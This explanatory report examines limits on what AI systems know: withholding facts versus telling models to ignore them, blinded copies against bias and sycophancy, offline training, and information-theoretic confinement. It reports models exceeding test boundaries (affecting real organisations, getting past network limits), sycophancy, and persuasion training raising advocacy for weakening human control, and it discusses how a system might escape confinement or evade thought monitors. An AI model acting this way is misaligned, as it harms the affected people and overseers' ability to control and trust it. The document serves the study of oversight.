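After a one-day delay, a traffic report whose value halves every hour would keep about one part in 17 million of its value, while a design code whose value halves every ten years would keep 99.98 percent. A stored copy of the web also introduces a delay, which grows until somebody refreshes the copy. With a refresh every 30 days, its pages lag the live web by 15 days on average.

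The operator prevents memory between sessions by starting each one from the same saved state, as Drexler suggested. The system then can't leave notes for its later sessions or build up a profile of the user over months, which also removes one source of users' attachment to it. But the engineer has to explain again that the site floods every spring, and a mistake she corrected on Monday can return on Tuesday. On a long job she would have to carry notes from one session to the next, which are also a kind of memory, but one she can read and edit.

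### Mathematics, news and the work in between

Mathematics depends less on current information than almost any other work. To prove a theorem, a system needs the relevant definitions and earlier results, and a valid proof from 1950 is still valid. A system with a five-year-old stored library might spend a week proving something that somebody else proved last month. That would waste effort, but the proof would be correct, and a program could check it without outside information.

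News analysis, at the other extreme, depends on current information. Without it, a system can list the usual reasons a currency falls, such as an interest-rate decision or a bad trade figure, but it can't tell which of them occurred this morning. If eight causes are equally likely, identifying the right one takes three bits of information from this morning, which better reasoning about last year's news can't supply.

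Both fields have exceptions. A mathematician choosing a problem needs to know what others have just solved. A journalist can paste in three reports of the same event and ask where they contradict each other, which requires no live access. A day's delay might even improve an account of an earthquake, because early casualty figures are often wrong.

Most other work needs something current, but often this is information about the case at hand and not about the wider world.

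| Task | What has to be current | Limits that would cost little |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Almost nothing | No retrieval, or an old stored library |
| Checking a bridge design | The drawings and the edition of the code | No retrieval, if the engineer supplies both |
| Monitoring a finished bridge | Readings from the strain gauges | No web access |
| Diagnosing a patient | Today's symptoms and test results | A stored medical library, no live web |
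| Reviewing a contract | The law that governs it | A stored legal library with frequent updates |
| Explaining this morning's news | Events in the world | No memory of earlier users |

A doctor needs a patient's latest blood test far more than the latest information on the web. In such cases, an operator can block an AI system's access to the live web and supply only the current test result, with little loss.

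### Withholding a fact and telling a model to ignore it

Telling a model not to use a fact is often easier than removing it from the context, but the fact can still affect the answer because the model computes every part of the answer from the whole context. To comply fully, the model would have to work out what it would have written if it had never seen the fact.

Withholding makes this unnecessary. Let S be the secret, X everything else the model receives and A its answer. If the model doesn't know S from training and never receives it,

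I(A; S | X) = 0

which means that the answer carries zero bits about the secret beyond what X already reveals. X may reveal a lot, especially to a strong reasoner. An instruction to ignore S comes with no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how well it works.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment with characters in games and simulations. The software behind a game usually records what each character can hear, see and understand, then passes the whole scene to a language model that writes one character's lines. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model can translate the Spanish but has to answer as a character who can't.

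Zhang wrote 480 scenes and gave each a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. For example, the mirror in the warehouse could become another object in another place. A model that is guessing will name the twin's fact about as often as the real one, so the score is the share of replies that used the real fact minus the share that used the twin's. If 70 percent of replies mentioned the real object or place and 5 percent mentioned the twin's, the score would be 65 percentage points.

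Eleven open-weight models averaged 60.7 points on one set of 96 scenes with invented characters. They scored 74.7 for speech the character couldn't hear, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. The average was the same on scenes where a model correctly stated, in a separate question, what the character could perceive, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain the result. Facts the characters couldn't perceive also affected what they did. When four of the models chose between two places for a character to search, moving the hidden object to one of those places raised the share of characters who searched there by 49 to 63 points.

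Zhang then had software rewrite each scene from the character's point of view before the model saw it. The software kept the events that the character could perceive and replaced the others with whatever the character could still observe, for example that Alex seemed to be putting something away. Use of forbidden facts fell from 60.7 points to zero, and use of permitted facts rose by 0.6 points. When Zhang deleted the hidden events instead of replacing them, the models also stopped leaking them, but characters mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the rewritten scenes.

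Models that filtered information themselves discarded much of what they were allowed to use. In a comparison of six models, self-filtering reduced the use of permitted foreign-language speech by 28.6 points and of permitted private messages by 41.2. When software did the filtering, the reductions were 3.7 and 3.3 points. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, reported only that somebody had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese, and its use of permitted speech fell from 86 percent to zero.

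In a milder method, the model listed what the character could perceive and then answered from that list. This removed about 65 percent of the leakage and reduced permitted use by only 2 points, but it failed when the list contained the secret. In cases involving speech the character couldn't understand, GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91 percent of its lists.

Leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in every main condition while still using about 99 percent of permitted facts, so a model can learn to keep such a boundary. But changing the layout of the scene, the character description and two other features of the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. An operator who tests an instruction in one format therefore can't assume that it will work in another.

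More reasoning helped some models more than others. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's use of speech in an unknown language fell from 26 points to 3, but most of the open-weight models improved little or not at all. Within two model families, larger versions often leaked more than the smallest, perhaps because the smallest were worse at interpreting what they were supposed to conceal.

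The scenes were short, and each contained a single hidden fact. The software also tracked exactly what every character could perceive, which is normal in games but rare in offices. To give an assistant only the files that a particular client may see, a company would first have to mark which clients may see each file. A wrong mark would either expose a secret or hide something the assistant needs.

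### Blinded copies

Some facts have to stay in the conversation. For example, a bank's assistant needs an applicant's name and title to write a letter, but the bank may want the lending decision to ignore sex and race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can decide as if it didn't know the applicant's sex or race.

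They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each came in eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. For every version they recorded the model's log-odds,

log (P(yes) ÷ P(no))

and measured how far this was from the same model's log-odds on the blinded version. A distance of zero means that the extra information made no difference. If a blinded model has a 50 percent chance of answering "yes", a shift of 1.34 raises it to 79 percent and a shift of 5.46 raises it to 99.6 percent.

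| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Judge only a version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the most direct request to answer without knowing moved them furthest. The instructions still mostly reduced the average differences between racial groups and between men and women. Both results are possible because an instruction can change the answers for everyone. The request to answer without knowing made both models much more likely to answer "yes", particularly where the blinded model would have answered "no". A bank that relied on that request might treat men and women more equally while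 approving loans that a blinded model would refuse.

A larger distance doesn't always change the decision. Moving the log-odds from 5 to 10 only raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3 to 99.995 percent. But some preferences reversed. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants and became biased against them when it tried to answer as if their gender were unknown.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself, which sees only the text it receives. When the researchers supplied a correctly blinded question and the copy's verdict, both models usually adopted the verdict. Their answers came closer to the truly blinded ones than they had under any instruction, and the models no longer significantly favoured or disfavoured any group.

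The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. Their requests usually left out explicit mentions of race and gender, but a third of GPT-4.1's and more than three quarters of Qwen's included gendered pronouns. In practice, separate software would probably have to write the blinded question or at least check it.

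The same method reduced sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, with an account from each party. The model always read both accounts, and only the labels showing which party was the user changed. Both models strongly favoured the user on average. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected this bias, so that it favoured the other party.

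The blinded copy received random letters, such as "Person D", instead of the labels. Favouritism fell sharply but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Whatever the cause, the model that gave the final answer still had information showing which party was the user. An operator could avoid this by showing the user the copy's answer directly.

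A blinded copy takes extra computing and makes the user wait longer, but an auditor can read exactly what the copy received. Both tested models are old, and the results for commercial models in Zhang's experiment suggest that newer ones are better at following an instruction to hold something back. Bias may still be harder to suppress than a hidden object, because a model can avoid the word "warehouse", but an applicant's race can affect a decision without any single word revealing it.

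### Offline training and evaluation

In October 2026, two leading developers cut off live internet access for models under development or evaluation. Anthropic disconnected all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). On October 9, the company had described several unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one type of case, its model Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved American government sites, though Anthropic reports minimal effects.

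An earlier incident did more harm. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

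OpenAI changed its training as well as its evaluations. On October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it described an offline environment for its most advanced models. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that these models now use a stored version of the web during training. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) summarises the company's reasons, which are the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. A capable model with the wrong goals could use a live connection to affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI intends to keep the policy until its safeguards improve.

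This change mainly stops the models from sending anything out, such as by submitting unwanted forms to real websites. It does little to limit what the models can learn, because the stored web still contains facts about viruses, psychology and AI. A model could still learn how to persuade the person who reads its answers.

OpenAI also requires that its limits hold when an agent keeps trying to get around them, which an instruction to stay offline could not ensure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that models have still got past network limits, including during OpenAI's tests of the new ones.

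OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching models to browse and to use web services. A model that practises on stored pages may get little experience with sites that change while it is reading them or reject its input. Offline evaluation may have a similar weakness, because a model that behaves well on stored pages won't necessarily do so on the live web. The model could also infer that it is being tested if it finds nothing newer than a certain date.

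Security has taken time and computing too. After a model reached the internet in September, OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks, by Kitson's account. Its tests of the new limits used hundreds of billions of tokens. Complete isolation isn't feasible because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, and the company has to secure each one.

These restrictions apply to research, where a model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, calls for sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers can use it. A customer who asks about this morning's news can therefore still get an answer from the live web.

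## How much a strong reasoner can infer from little information

Controls on retrieval and memory limit what information reaches a running system, but a good reasoner may still work out a withheld fact from the information it is allowed to have.

Suppose an engineer wants an AI system to check a bridge design without learning which town the bridge is for. There are 4,096 equally likely towns, so identifying the right one takes 12 bits. The engineer gives the system three figures: the soil stiffness, which one town in eight shares; the ground acceleration to allow for, which one in 16 shares; and the wind speed, which one in eight shares. If these clues are independent, they carry 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 bits and leave four possible towns. A system that doesn't know how wind speeds vary across the country can't use the last clue, so it is left with 32. The engineer could hide the town better by rounding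 the figures up, but the system would then test the bridge against loads it will never bear and might reject a good design.

Let S be the withheld fact and D all the information the system has, including its trained-in knowledge. However well the system reasons about D, it can't learn more than I(S; D) bits about S on average. Better reasoning brings it closer to this limit but doesn't raise it. The limit is at least ten bits for the town and zero for a random password that has left no trace in D.

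### Confinement by counting bits

Some advocates of input-side limits have tried to turn this ceiling into a guarantee. They start from the idea that a system needs information about its surroundings to control them. Suppose that a certain outcome, such as escaping from its operators' computers, requires a minimum amount of information about the outside world. If

I_held < I_needed

then the system can't bring about the outcome, however intelligent it is. The argument allows for the most capable system imaginable, one that instantly draws every valid conclusion from its data. Such a system can gain information only from what it started with and from its sensors, and the operator can try to restrict both. Sensors are hard to restrict, because even a cheap camera might pick up vibrations from nearby voices.

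Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a theorem that supports part of this argument. They measure disorder as entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible state of the thing under control. They then compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first measures the state:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the disorder the measuring controller removes, ΔH_open is the most a controller that takes no measurements could remove, and I(X; C) is the number of bits the measurement gives about the state. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

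A lock has 1,024 settings, and only one opens it. The dial is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 distances from that setting, which amounts to ten bits of disorder. A controller that doesn't know the distance can turn the dial as far as it likes, but all the distances stay equally likely, so the lock opens one time in 1,024. If the controller learns four bits that identify which of 16 groups of 64 distances contains the actual one, it can turn the dial so that the remaining distance always falls within the same 64. That leaves six bits of disorder, and the lock opens one time in 64. The controller needs all ten bits to open the lock every time.

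Some actions can reduce disorder without information, though turning a dial can't. Bolt cutters open the lock from any setting, so they remove all ten bits even if the controller knows nothing about the combination. Touchette and Lloyd make the general point that a controller needs no measurement if its actions can force many different states into one. A system that can lock its operators out of the building might not need to predict how they will react to a plan. Limiting what a system knows therefore works only if its actions are limited too.

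Repeated attempts also supply information, because each failure rules out a setting. If the controller can keep trying and can tell whether the lock has opened, it will succeed within 1,024 tries if it starts with no information, or within 64 if it starts with four bits. An operator who counts only the documents that go into the system will miss this information, because error messages and rejected requests are also inputs.

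Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is more encouraging about systems that keep changing. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow quickly. If the uncertainty at least doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the theorem implies that the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Without live readings, the controller would soon lose control, however good its earlier data were.

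### A short password with a large effect

The case for input limits would be stronger if N extra bits of observation gave a system at most N extra bits of influence over what happens. One way to measure this influence is to give the system a random goal, let it act, and count how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

By this measure, a few bits of observation can make an enormous difference. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A system that knows the password conveys all million bits, while one that has to guess it gets through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and so conveys, on average, about a billionth of a bit per attempt.

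Learning even one bit can greatly increase how much a system can convey through its actions. Suppose its action is a 1,000-digit binary number that takes effect only if the last digit matches a hidden one. A system that doesn't know the hidden digit can convey about 500 bits on average, while one that knows it can convey 999. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) puts the number of bits that can be unlocked in general at "arbitrarily many".

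This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which measures how much more predictable a thing becomes. Without the password, the channel is already almost perfectly predictable because nothing comes out of it. The password lets the system choose among a vast number of possible outcomes, and the theorem doesn't measure that gain.

Advocates of the bit-counting approach have replied that a password is useful only because it leads to more information. They argue that if the operator blocks the follow-up, the immediate benefit can't exceed the password plus what the system already knew. This reply works if the password opens an archive that the system wants to read, but not for the channel, where the system sends the password and the message together and reads nothing afterwards. The message can be something the system composed itself, such as a computer program.

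The original inequality still holds, because a system without the password lacks information that the outcome requires. But the missing information may be only 50 bits, or about six characters of text, while a set of bridge drawings can contain many millions of bits. A limit on total information that is high enough to allow the drawings therefore can't guarantee that a password is excluded.

An operator could instead withhold only the dangerous information, such as login details and the layout of the network. This is much more practical and would keep most of the system's usefulness. But it gives up the guarantee, because somebody has to recognise every dangerous item, including those the system could infer from the permitted documents.

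### Measuring the information in a real model

To apply the inequality, an operator needs a number for each side. Mathematicians can calculate the information that a system has about a small artificial world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a world with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each. Unknown probabilities determine where each action leads, and every set of probabilities is equally likely at the start. A plan that names one action for each state is one of *m*ⁿ possible plans, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the best. Learning which plan is best therefore gives

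log₂(*m*ⁿ) = *n* log₂ *m*

bits about the world. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The goal makes no difference, provided that the system prefers some states to others.

Nobody can list the possible states of the outside world, or say how probable each one was before a language model's training began. The size of the model's file sets an upper limit on how much information it holds, but the limit is too high to be useful. Seven billion weights stored at 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits, and the operator wants to know whether a particular 50 are among them. The amount of information needed for an escape is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the easiest route, which the operator may not have thought of.

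Investigators can sometimes work out the least a system must have known from what it did. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd use their theorem to find the minimum information a controller must have gathered to perform as well as it did. If a system that can only turn the dial opens the lock every time, it must have had all ten bits. This method could prove that a secret had leaked, but only after the system had used it.

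Counting the bits in a message can also understate what a good reasoner learns from it. *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory*, by Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues, studies receivers that can make deductions. A sender can use fewer bits with such a receiver, because it will work out the rest. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a consequence that the researchers call "Less Is More". A sender may want to convey only certain facts, but the shortest message that conveys them may reveal others too, because the shortest messages are general ones that cover several situations.

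In the bridge example, too, the town's name is shorter than a list of soil, earthquake and wind figures, but a well-informed system can derive all those figures from the name, along with who probably commissioned the bridge. An operator who tried to minimise the number of bits given to the system would choose the name and reveal more.

The same theory suggests that false beliefs are harder to overcome than ignorance. According to IBM Research, correcting a receiver takes more bits than informing one that lacks the facts, and the ratio grows without limit as the false beliefs become more specific and more strongly held. Even so, misleading a model about dangerous subjects may not work, because false biology often raised the test scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

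### Learning about people by computation alone

The argument for counting bits assumes that the system already has every conclusion that follows from its information, whereas a real system has to compute them. A person who is asked whether 8,051 is prime may not know, but can work out that it is 83 × 97. They have then learned something, even though nobody told them anything and the answer was fixed from the start. Similarly, a system with a rough description of its operators could learn more about them by running simulations, without receiving any new data.

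TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, calls this logical information and suggests a way to measure it. Take a good predictor with limited computing time and a list K of results that it already has. To see how informative one computation, X, is about another, Y, compare the predictor's probabilities before and after it learns the result of X:

P(Y | K) and P(Y | K, X = *x*)

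The information a predictor with limited time can use differs from information in the standard theory. Let A and B be the results of two hard, unrelated calculations that each give 0 or 1, and let C be 1 if the results differ and 0 otherwise. In the standard theory, learning A alone gives no information about C, since B could still be either 0 or 1. But a predictor that is given A can use all its time to work on B. It might then become 80 percent sure of the right answer for C, which would reduce its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72.

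An overseer might use this measure to keep a system from modelling its operators. The system would ask permission before running any computation. The overseer would refuse if the result would make the operators' reactions much easier to predict, and otherwise add the result to a shared list. The system could then do any amount of reasoning about how to cure cancer while learning almost nothing about the people who would approve the cure. TsviBT doesn't think this would work, and the difficulties are serious.

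The most serious problem is that useful work reveals information about people. For example, a search for a treatment that doctors will accept reveals what they will accept. More abstract work has the same problem, because a faster way to invert matrices helps with predicting people as well as with chemistry. If the overseer forbids all work that reveals anything about the operators, little useful work remains.

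An overseer that can already predict the operators perfectly will approve everything, because no result can improve its predictions. As the list of results grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it may become able to predict the operators this well. Refusals also reveal to the system which computations are informative about people.

An overseer who measures only an AI system's total uncertainty can miss what the system has learned. Suppose that a reviewer either accepts a plan or rejects it with one of four explanations. At first, acceptance has a probability of one half and the explanations are equally likely, so the system's uncertainty about the response is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits. The system then computes that the reviewer will certainly reject the plan, but not which explanation they'll give. The uncertainty is still 2 bits, so the overseer would see no change,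 even though the system now knows the verdict and could use such computations to discard every plan the reviewer would reject.

Watching a system's thoughts for a forbidden concept is no easier. TsviBT's later essay *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022) argues that if developers punish a system for thinking about something, or remove the part that thinks about it, the system will tend to build a substitute. A system barred from thinking about coffee cups could still calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density without connecting the calculation to coffee. Similarly, a bridge checker that had lost its concept of a reviewer might learn to predict "the step that accepts or rejects designs" and which faults get past it.

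A substitute that closely copies the original should be easy to find, because either one would reveal a lot about the other. TsviBT expects trouble finding substitutes that are partial, spread across many other skills, or rebuilt only when needed. The essay relies on thought experiments, so it doesn't establish how often such substitutes would arise in a language model.

### Hints scattered through training data

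*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, gave early experimental evidence that language models can recover withheld facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that each gave a small clue to a fact none of them stated. In one task, the examples gave only distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then say that the city was Paris. Distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate a place on a map, so deleting a city's name from every document doesn't conceal which city it is.

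The models did this on five kinds of task without writing out any reasoning, and could use the inferred fact in new problems. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. Sometimes the models inferred the fact from training but failed to infer it when given the same examples in the context. A developer who tests a set of documents by pasting them into a conversation could therefore underestimate what a model will learn by training on them.

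Later work found that models can infer facts about their own training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) recounts experiments in which models could describe the behaviour that developers were training them to display. This weakens any plan to hide from a model what its developers reward, because the model can infer it from the training examples. The paper itself studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain behaviour they see. For instance, a model that had read that a certain chatbot always answers in rhyme might see some rhyming answers and conclude that this chatbot wrote them.

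Models can also infer which sources to trust. In other experiments that *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes, the training data included facts that agreed with some sources and contradicted others, and the models learned more from the reliable ones. This is another reason to doubt that planting false information would work for long, since a model that saw enough true facts alongside it might learn to discount it.

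In the city task, however, the model had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to recognise it. Reconstructing a whole subject that is missing from the training data is much harder. The filtered models that scored near chance on dangerous biology evidently hadn't managed this, though they were small. *Connecting the Dots* calls for more realistic tests and closer study of how the ability changes with model size.

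### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about how much a far better reasoner could do with very little data. In it, humanity receives a mysterious signal at one bit per second. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the signal starts roughly repeating itself. People divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that neighbouring groups differ in about seven bits, whereas random groups would differ in 16. They guess that the signal is a picture, then notice that it changes less in one direction than in the other, which doesn't fit a picture on an ordinary square grid.

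According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still very inefficiently, and a huge team working bit by bit could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky goes further and claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

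In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the computational physicist titotal calls the passage wrong "or at least misleading". Some arithmetic supports the objection. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. A parabola passes through any three such points, so three frames fit constant acceleration however the apple moved, and it would take a fourth to test the law.

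Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's would be far harder. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. Over 22 millimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel of the webcam might cover a millimetre. Three small colour frames contain about 22 million bits, but practically none of them help show which theory is true. If two theories predict the same pictures, no reasoner, however intelligent, can use the pictures to choose between them.

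Yudkowsky's argument has a weaker requirement, that the reasoner only think of the theory. The mathematics existed before Einstein needed it, and a reasoner that went through possible laws in order of simplicity might reach general relativity fairly early. It would also reach an enormous number of wrong laws, many of them simpler. For example, a constant downward pull is enough to simulate an apple falling in a room. A real reasoner, unlike the ideal one, would also have limited computation for going through all the candidates.

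Thinking of the right answer can be enough if the system can then test it. A system with a thousand candidate theories and a laboratory can keep testing them until it finds the right one, but without a laboratory or further data it can't narrow them down. Denying a system feedback may therefore protect more than removing some of the documents it starts with.

Training a model only on text from before a chosen date offers a more realistic test, because its developers know what people discovered next. A model trained on physics up to 1904 would have the geometry that Einstein later used and know that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. If it arrived at general relativity, it would have inferred a law absent from its training text. The developers would have to rule out leaks, such as a modern preface to an old book, and a question that pointed to Mercury would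 give away part of the answer. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because old text is scarce and a model trained only on it would probably reason less well.

How far reasoning can replace missing information depends mostly on what is missing.

| Withheld fact | What may still reveal it | What better reasoning adds |
|---|---|---|
| A random password | Nothing, if no trace remains | Nothing |
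| This morning's blood test | Symptoms and earlier results | A better estimate, but not the reading |
| The town where a bridge will stand | Soil, wind and earthquake figures | Often enough to identify it |
| People's dislike of losses | Novels, sales manuals, arguments | Probably most of it |
| The law of falling bodies | Almost any record of moving objects | Nearly all of it |
| Which mutation makes a virus spread | Chemistry and related viruses | A shorter list to test |

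Predicting the effect of a mutation in a virus is the difficult case for anyone worried about misuse. In principle the effect follows from physics and chemistry, but calculating it may take longer than running an experiment. A system that had never read about the virus might still narrow 200 candidate mutations to ten. Even without identifying the right one, it would have saved an attacker 95 percent of the laboratory work.

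## What makes AI systems persuasive

A model may learn or infer a great deal about people but be persuasive for other reasons. A developer who wants to limit a model's influence while keeping its ability to reason needs to know where its persuasiveness comes from. The developer can leave persuasiveness out of training if it is a separate skill, but if it comes from knowing many facts and arranging them well, removing it would also damage the abilities that make the model useful.

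### The Levers experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 17 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is

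effect = mean final rating after persuasion − mean final rating in the control group

with an adjustment for people's starting views. If the two groups finished at 58 and 48, the effect would be 10 points.

Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants would have been paid the same if they had stopped after two exchanges.

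Larger models persuaded better. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added an estimated 1.59 points:

gain ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

Post-training could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and the researchers believe the two differ only in post-training. A developer would need about 160 times the computing power to get the same gain from scale alone, according to the formula. But the formula is least reliable for leading models. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain from scale was only 0.32 points and could easily have been zero.

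The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. A reward model worked better. It predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the user's mind, and software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for open models and raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average.

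These results suggest that developers have some control over persuasiveness, because they can choose not to reward it in post-training. But they would also have to measure it, because it may increase unintentionally. The experiments don't show that OpenAI meant to make GPT-4o more persuasive, so the increase may have been a side effect of training for something else. Developers who publish a model's weights also can't stop others from adding a reward model. This method doesn't change the weights and picks from replies the model could already write, so part of the ability to persuade existed before anyone trained for it.

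### Rewarding a model for changing minds

A model can also learn persuasion directly. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a theory from economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what information to reveal to a receiver. The sender can gain even though the receiver knows how the sender decides and draws the correct conclusions.

Suppose the company behind a bridge checker profits from repairs, and an engineer repairs any joint that is at least 50 percent likely to be faulty. In fact, 30 percent of joints are faulty. A system that reported the condition of every joint would lead to repairs on 30 percent of them. Now suppose that it flags every faulty joint and also three in seven of the sound ones as needing attention. It flags

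0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

or 60 percent of joints. Half of those are faulty, so the engineer repairs them all. She knows the rule for flagging and makes no mistake in her reasoning, but the number of repairs has doubled. The theory's main constraint is that her beliefs must average out to their starting point, and here they do, since 0.6 × 50 percent + 0.4 × 0 percent = 30 percent.

Cheng and You had language models play both sender and receiver in debates on disputed claims. They trained a sender with 3 billion weights by rewarding it for moving the receiver up a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Training raised the receiver's average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. That is close to the 0.44 achieved by a model with 70 billion weights, but far below the 1.27 achieved by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The trained sender also did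 better against two receivers not used in training, though for one of them the average shift rose only from 0.80 to 0.87.

This is weak evidence about people, because they only checked whether the receivers' reactions in some transcripts looked reasonable. The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small sender moved one receiver by 0.21 points and another by 1.34.

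Training a model to persuade can also change what it does unasked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. They then simulated users who disagreed with a claim and counted how often the model argued for it without being told to persuade. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on malicious replies.

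| Subject of the claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion training | After training on malicious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

A developer who trained a shopping assistant to recommend products more forcefully might therefore get one that also argues for conspiracy theories. The figures count attempts to persuade, and don't measure whether those attempts succeeded. They also come from one small model with one training run for each version.

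Chang and colleagues also tried steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, as the unlearning method R-MUSE does. They used directions associated with malice, flattery, making things up, or persuasion. None of these reliably increased unprompted persuasion, and on several subjects it fell slightly. They did not test whether steering away from persuasion would reduce it, but since steering toward it did little, there is little reason to expect a larger effect from the reverse.

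### Facts, true and false

In the political experiments, the models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological techniques did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

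The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among models with commercial post-training.

Personal information mattered much less. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons, and in later experiments the researchers also used details such as age, education and political party. Using this information added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Hiding a user's profile would therefore do little to make a political chatbot of this kind less persuasive. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of a companion chatbot that has months of conversations with a user to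 draw on.

Models were often less accurate when they gave more information. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. An AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

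| | Average conversation | Conversations designed to persuade most |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
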